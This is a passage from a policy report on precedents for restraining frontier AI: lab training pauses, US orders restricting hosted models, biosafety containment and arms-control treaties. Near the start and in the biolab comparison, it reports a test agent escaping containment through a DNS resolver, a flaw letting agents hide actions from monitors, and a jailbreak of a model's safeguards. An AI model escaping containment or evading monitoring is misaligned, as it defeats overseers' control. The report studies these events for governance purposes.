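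OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join in. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it within days, with stronger safeguards, at most five weeks after the first warning about it. By September 11, Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power, according to Siddiqui's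 *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

Containment failed again on September 20, when an agent in a test found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), Kahn concluded that the improvements made after July had not been sufficient. The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on October 1 with internet access barred, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

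OpenAI thus did more to keep its promise than a cynic would have predicted, giving up research time while a competitor continued. But it also decided for itself what to stop and when the safeguards were good enough to resume, and its first decision to resume was premature. Outsiders had little means of checking. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, much as Anthropic had revised its own policy when a threshold came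 near.

Anthropic later slowed down too, although it no longer promised to. By the end of November it had disclosed a six-week delay in pretraining (the first stage of training) a new frontier model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says no safety incident prompted the delay.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

These halts lasted between 11 days and six weeks, except for the halt to OpenAI's largest run, for which the company gave no end date. A company can tolerate losing a few weeks, but Anthropic's original promise could have required it to stop until the safeguards were built, which might have taken years.

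A simple example shows why it is so hard for a company to stop development alone. Suppose two equally advanced companies each choose whether to stop or continue, and each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A company gets 4 if it continues while the other stops, because it takes the lead. Each gets 3 if both stop, because both are safer and neither falls behind, and 2 if both continue. A company that stops alone gets 1, because it loses its position and still faces the danger from its rival. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both continue and get 2 when they could have had 3.

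An unconditional promise to stop does not solve this problem, because the rival can continue and get 4. If one company instead promises to stop only if the other does, the rival gets 3 if both stop and 2 if both continue. The rival now has a reason to stop, and the company that made the promise never ends up with 1. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise is therefore good evidence that companies will not commit to a long halt alone, but weak evidence about what they would do if their rivals stopped too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a similar point at the end of November when they called for shared safety standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage.

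The example assumes that a company can see whether its rival has stopped. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that it would often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its remaining promises had been met. With more than two companies, one holdout can release all the others from their promises. The companies would also need to agree on what should trigger a halt, and Anthropic had trouble deciding whether even its own models had crossed a threshold it had set.

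## The US orders that restricted AI models in June 2026

In the cases so far, the developer decided what to hold back and when to resume. In June 2026 the US government intervened twice. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Only the Commerce Department's action was a legal order backed by penalties.

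### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he had called off a signing in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and the version he later signed was narrower.

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with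 officials to choose those partners.

The executive order thus makes review voluntary. A developer that declines faces no penalty, and section 3(c) bars officials from using section 3 as authority to require a license. But that clause limits only section 3, so the government kept its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and kept Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, for selected partners. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on June 11. Officials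 then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said they had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

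In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. It wanted a transparent process, set out in a statute and based on technical facts, but did not oppose government power over releases as such.

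The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks compared the result to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models had found the same flaws that Fable found for Amazon. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had bypassed the safeguards within days would find a worse bypass.

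Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

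### Whether the order was lawful

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

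Neither provision is likely to cover the order. The second concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. A more basic problem is that a person who types a question to Fable and reads the answer never receives the model. Mayer Brown, a law firm, pointed to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce had treated using software remotely as different from exporting it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

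Commerce could reply that access to Fable amounts to possession of it, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal framework at least plausible on its face and suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

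An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The doubts had not delayed compliance by even a day, because a company that ignored the letter while waiting for a court to rule would have risked prosecution.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 before the order to Anthropic. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

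The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 partners. OpenAI gave the government the names of customers and received feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the public and from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

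The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

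No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to a rival that refused a request. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made the threat almost explicit in July, when he told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result a backdoor licensing regime.

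### Suspicions about the government's motive

Many observers wondered whether the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any link to that dispute, but hours earlier he had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as The National (2026) reported. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

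Other evidence favors the security explanation. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) mentions that officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and held off when Anthropic withdrew that access. The request to OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, also suggests that the government cared about what the models could do. The most likely explanation is that officials had a real concern and less patience with a company they already disliked. This is hard to check because they gave no reasons in the letter. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what principle separated Anthropic's models from those of other companies.

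### Control over hosted models

Anthropic could comply within hours, and the government could affect every user with one letter, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but the weights stay on those servers. The servers are therefore a *chokepoint*, a necessary input or service with so few suppliers that controlling the suppliers controls the technology.

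The order also stopped software that other companies had built on the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that called either model automatically. Even a scaffold hidden on a private computer stops working when the host shuts off the model it depends on. Anyone with an account could confirm that the models were off, but it would have been much harder to check whether Anthropic's foreign employees had stopped using them inside the company.

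An open-weight model has no such switch, because its developer cannot recall downloaded copies or add a new classifier to them. A government could forbid an American company to publish the weights, but an order issued three days after release, as this one was, would come too late. It might also lack a legal basis, since the export rules exempt software already widely available. A government could still penalize people for using the model, but it would have to find them one at a time.

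Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was one of the three models that found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. It stayed available during the 18 days Fable was off the market. In *The Wrong Lever*, the blogger adakonig argued that shutting down hosted models pushes users toward open ones, which no executive order can reach. This is a serious objection to restricting a hosted model whose abilities are already available elsewhere, but a weaker objection to restricting a model that is well ahead of the open ones, as Anthropic believed Mythos 5 was in hacking.

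### How long the government held firm

The law can clearly restrict a deployed model if the developer hosts it. The two cases are less encouraging about whether a government will keep the restriction in place. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days.

The government also came under commercial pressure. Foreign customers had learned that Washington could take away an American model overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to them as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Rozenshtein expected a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

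But the government wanted better safeguards, not a permanent ban, and both companies made changes. It also accepted incomplete protection. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so requiring immunity might have kept Fable off the market indefinitely. Neither case tested whether officials would keep restrictions in place if a developer had no fix to offer.

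The choice of legal instrument also made the restriction easy to lift. Lutnick imposed it by letter, without the review that other departments give license applications, and he ended it by letter. Congress would need much longer to pass a statute, but a commerce secretary could not repeal it.

Since July the administration has mostly relied on agreements. That month it was reportedly moving to decide who gets early access to future models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In August it completed the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, and the companies at a White House meeting accepted it. The administration did not publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that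 open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. On September 30 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued another order against a particular model by early December. Its main new restriction, in November, concerned advanced chips and remote access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration regulation that would have extended export controls to model weights but was never enforced.

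## High-containment biology laboratories

Biologists have kept dangerous organisms isolated for decades while continuing to study them, much as early writers on AI hoped to do with advanced models. A laboratory that works on Ebola keeps the virus in a sealed room, admits a few trained people, and sends out only its findings. United States law requires part of this isolation and penalizes violations, whereas companies could end the isolation of AI products whenever they liked.

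### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and many other countries have similar systems. The table draws on GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, and adds a typical organism for each level.

| Level | Organisms | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Coat, gloves and eye protection at an open bench |
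| 2 | Moderate risk if swallowed, inhaled or touched | *Salmonella* | Ventilated safety cabinet for work that makes splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Can spread through the air and kill | Tuberculosis bacteria | All work in a cabinet, often with respirators |
| 4 | Life-threatening, high risk of airborne spread, no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | Airtight laboratory, filtered exhaust air, often full-body suits |

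Staff choose the biosafety level based on both the organism and what they plan to do with it, since an experiment that sprays droplets into the air is riskier than one that does not.

At level 4, fans keep the air pressure inside the laboratory lower than outside, so if a seal fails, air leaks in rather than out. Exhaust air passes through filters fine enough to trap viruses. In most of these laboratories, workers wear a sealed suit that receives clean air through a hose, and they go through a disinfectant shower before taking it off. Staff treat liquid waste with heat or chemicals before it reaches the sewer, and sterilize solid waste with steam. The institution also trains and vets its workers, keeps an inventory of its samples, and plans for accidents.

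### Who enforces the rules

Many of these rules are only advice. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) jointly publish the manual that defines the levels. It is not a regulation, although most American laboratories base their own policies on it. But institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering must follow the agency's separate guidelines to keep their funding. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending these conditions to research on all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

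The strictest American rules cover a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, called select agents, which includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce these rules through the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory must register before holding a select agent, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, report any loss or release, and admit inspectors. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the people responsible can face fines or prison.

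The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. In its annual report, the program concluded that laboratories were compliant overall and that none of the few incidents that year had put the public at significant risk. This is a regulator's opinion of its own system, and it covers only registered laboratories. Since 2003, federal authorities have learned of at least 100 cases of select agents in places not registered to hold them.

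No comparable international authority exists. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance on laboratory safety, but no global body regulates its use, as *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* points out. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but does not license or inspect laboratories.

### The number of top-level laboratories

About 50 level 4 laboratories are probably in operation, but there is no international register. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports published totals of 43, 69 and 110. Counts differ even for the United States, where in 2008 one organization listed 12 level 4 laboratories, including some under construction, while government auditors counted five.

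The total of 69 comes from Global BioLabs, a mapping project at King's College London and George Mason University, and includes laboratories that were planned or under construction. Gregory Koblentz, one of the project's leaders, told Congress that the total had risen from 59 in 23 countries in 2021 to 69 in 27 countries in 2023. Koblentz (2023) also said most of the new construction was in Asia. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* put the number at 51, apparently counting only laboratories already operating.

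The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 with 25 about a decade earlier. That probably exaggerates the growth, since *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites a count of 38 in 2010 and 2011. According to GAO, 19 countries and Taiwan had working level 4 laboratories by February 2026, and four more countries were planning or building them.

Strict isolation has not kept this kind of research rare. Governments built more laboratories after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003 because they wanted vaccines and tests. Good containment may even have helped the field grow by making the work acceptable to the public. But each new laboratory adds a place where an accident can happen. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found that about three quarters of the laboratories in operation are in cities.

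### Escapes

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, fell ill with smallpox. The last natural case had occurred in Somalia the previous October. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died in September, and her mother caught the disease from her but survived. A government inquiry suspected that the virus had traveled through a duct, but the route remains disputed. A court later cleared the university of breaking safety law.

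The virus that causes SARS escaped from laboratories at least three times in the year after the epidemic ended in July 2003. A student in Singapore caught it that August from a contaminated sample of a different virus. Garbuglia and colleagues list other faults at that laboratory, including poor training, poor records and problems with air filters. In December a researcher in Taiwan caught SARS in a level 4 laboratory. The worst escape was from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing in April 2004. It led to 11 infections and exposed 747 people to the virus. The mother of one infected student died.

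In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which is harmless to people but ruinous for cattle farmers, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The virus had leaked from a nearby high-containment site through old, damaged drainage pipes. Investigators could trace it because it was a 1967 strain that vaccine makers used and that no longer circulated among animals.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is an attempt to count all such events, based on medical journals, three incident databases and some news reports, in English, Chinese and German. It lists 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes, 12 of which went beyond the building's containment. Mistakes in procedure caused 69% of the infections. Only three infections involved organisms in the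 highest risk group.

The largest escape by far was in 2019, when a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant. Bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock, escaped and infected 10,528 people.

These figures are far from complete. Most countries do not require laboratories to report accidents, and Blacksell and colleagues warned that their data might cover only a small fraction of the total. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, almost certainly because Americans report more of them. Reports to the CDC give some idea of how much the published record omits. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of select agents, 11 of which involved infections. Many were minor, so they are not equivalent to the 16 escapes in the review, but they all came from one country in seven years.

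Newer reviews have found more cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,126 incidents, of which 81 were fatal and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. In its statistical models, higher containment was associated with better outcomes. The study included only reported incidents, so it could not estimate how often laboratories at each containment level have accidents.

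### Smallpox at two sites

After the Birmingham case, the WHO had a strong argument for reducing the number of laboratories that held smallpox virus. It had already been asking them to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two places officially kept the virus, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994. WHO teams inspect both sites. WHO member states planned to destroy the remaining virus in the 1990s but have repeatedly delayed, partly so that scientists can use the virus to test vaccines and drugs.

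The arrangement has lasted about four decades, but for most of that time it was less complete than people believed. In July 2014, workers clearing an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in boxes dated from 1946 to 1964. Nobody had hidden the vials, and nobody became infected. Inspections of the two official sites could not have found them.

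Technology has created a second weakness. A team at the University of Alberta led by David Evans built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The work, published in 2018, cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but the genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s, and a skilled team could probably make smallpox with similar methods. Controlling the two freezers is therefore no longer enough, and governments also have to worry about who can order DNA and who has the skill to assemble it.

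### Pauses on dangerous research

Isolation limits where scientists may do an experiment. In a few cases, scientists or governments have stopped a kind of experiment altogether, usually *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. For example, a team might change a bird flu virus so that it spreads between mammals, to learn which mutations to watch for in nature.

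Flu researchers first tried a voluntary pause. In January 2012, after an outcry over two such experiments, the leading laboratories agreed to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Few laboratories did this work, so a handful of scientists could agree to stop and notice if someone broke the agreement.

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014. In January of that year, a CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu. That summer, other CDC staff had handled live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and the forgotten smallpox had turned up. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. In 2017 the government adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals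 for such experiments, and that December NIH lifted the pause.

President Trump began another pause on May 5, 2025, with an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. A stricter policy from 2024 was due to take effect the day after the order, but it never did at the health department. In the meantime, the department's agencies kept using rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017 alongside the order.

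The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on July 20, 2026, permanently bars federal money for research that is likely to make an organism more harmful, more contagious or more resistant to treatment, among other outcomes, if the result could do serious damage to society. It also bars recreating an extinct organism, which would rule out a federally funded attempt to rebuild smallpox. If a project might be barred, an independent body has to review it first. Scientists classify their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for biology for up to five years.

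The policy kept the 2025 suspension in force until agencies had set up the new reviews and issued detailed guidance, which was due within 120 days, by mid-November. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reported that 40 suspended projects would stay on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

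The critics are right that the boundary is hard to draw. An experiment that makes a virus resistant to a drug may be dangerous, or it may show doctors which drug will fail next. A narrow list of banned experiments is easy to follow but misses new dangers, while a broad definition also covers tuberculosis research that few people fear.

The policy also has two large gaps. It does not ban privately funded research, and its drafters admitted that only a new law could stop all of it. It also permits most work done only on computers, including designing new organisms with software, although federal rules apply once a federally funded scientist proposes to make one.

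### How far the comparison with AI goes

A virus laboratory has little reason to let its viruses out, because people can use the knowledge, tests and vaccines it produces without going near the virus. But isolating an AI model takes away much of what its developer sells. Vaccine factories are the closest biological equivalent to AI developers, because they grow organisms in bulk for profit. They account for a quarter of the escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found, including the one in Lanzhou, but even they gain nothing from a leak.

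This difference matters less for models that a developer is still testing, because the developer, like a virologist, wants to study something dangerous without letting it out. Biological containment is therefore a much better precedent for legal rules about test environments than for a ban on connected products.

Model weights are also easier to copy than pathogens. Someone who steals a pathogen has to carry a vial out of the building, and the buyer needs a laboratory to grow it, whereas stolen weights are a file that can be on thousands of computers the same day. The synthesis of horsepox has narrowed this gap, since a virus's genetic sequence is also a file, although turning it into a virus still takes skill and equipment. Pathogens are worse in one respect, because a contagious virus that escapes spreads from person to person by itself, while a frontier model needs expensive chips to run.

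Unlike a pathogen, an AI model can look for a way out of containment, and this difference should worry AI developers most. Engineers who design a level 4 laboratory have to prevent leaks, human error and theft, but not deliberate escape attempts by the virus. In September 2026, OpenAI's test agent found its own route to an outside chatbot. AI developers do have one advantage, because they can log a model's every action, while biologists cannot follow every particle of a virus. But the log helps only if a person or another program reads it in time.

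Governments would also need a different tool to pause AI research. The United States could halt gain-of-function work without a new law because it funded so much of that research. The leading AI companies fund their own research, so withholding grants would hardly slow them. Officials would need a law that applies to private companies or control over something the companies need to operate.

Scientists have put up with suits, showers, inspections and paperwork for decades, and two sites still hold the world's official smallpox stocks, which disproves the claim that people always abandon isolation once it becomes inconvenient. But legally required isolation has never prevented every leak, even at biosafety level 4. The leaks have been manageable because health officials could trace and quarantine the people exposed, as they did in Beijing, or because the organism did not spread easily between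 people, as in Lanzhou. A similar system for AI would be worth having if people could notice and reverse a model's escape. If a single escape could be catastrophic, the record of these laboratories is a reason not to rely on isolation alone.

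## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements

Governments have also agreed to restrict whole classes of weapons. Three treaties cover nearly every country, but they differ in *verification*, which is how outsiders can check whether a restriction is being followed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants, and under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they track scarce nuclear material.

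### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not, and nobody checks the reports.

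The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, and it broke the treaty from the start. It built a network called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but worked with military laboratories to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The program employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

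*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the Biological Weapons Convention as "notoriously violated" and notes that it lacks formal verification. Soviet behavior under another treaty suggests that the two facts are connected. After signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev's government destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. During the same years, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, continued its work in violation of the convention. Soviet leaders may simply have valued the missiles less, but inspections could also explain why they complied with the INF Treaty.

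Diplomats later spent six years drafting an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and production facilities, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which completed the destruction of the about 72,000 metric tons of weapons that members had declared. Members had also declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

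The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less successful at eliminating weapons that countries don't declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in several attacks, one of which killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might be linked to the old program, several times as many as Syria had declared.

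Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. Six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Laboratories found a related poison in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Britain and its allies blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility for both attacks.

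The convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, citing a 2021 source, says no member had ever demanded one.

Inspections thus worked well for large arsenals that governments had declared, but badly for small or hidden ones. Chemical weapons were destroyed partly because of verification and partly because many armies had already decided they were of little use.

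### The spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, but requires them to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and may use nuclear energy if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

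In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates that countries have started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Including South Africa, ten countries have built a bomb, which would leave roughly 21 to 28 efforts that never produced one.

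The count includes governments that only discussed the idea, and some governments gave up for reasons other than the treaty. The United States, for example, put heavy pressure on its allies South Korea and Taiwan. But inspections made such pressure easier to apply, because a country that had stopped could prove it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons program as a member in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded with a stronger inspection agreement that also covers undeclared sites, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

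Iran is the most urgent case now. It has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). It has also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared last year (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That estimate is for June 13, 2025, and the agency does not know where the uranium is now (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

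### The end of New START

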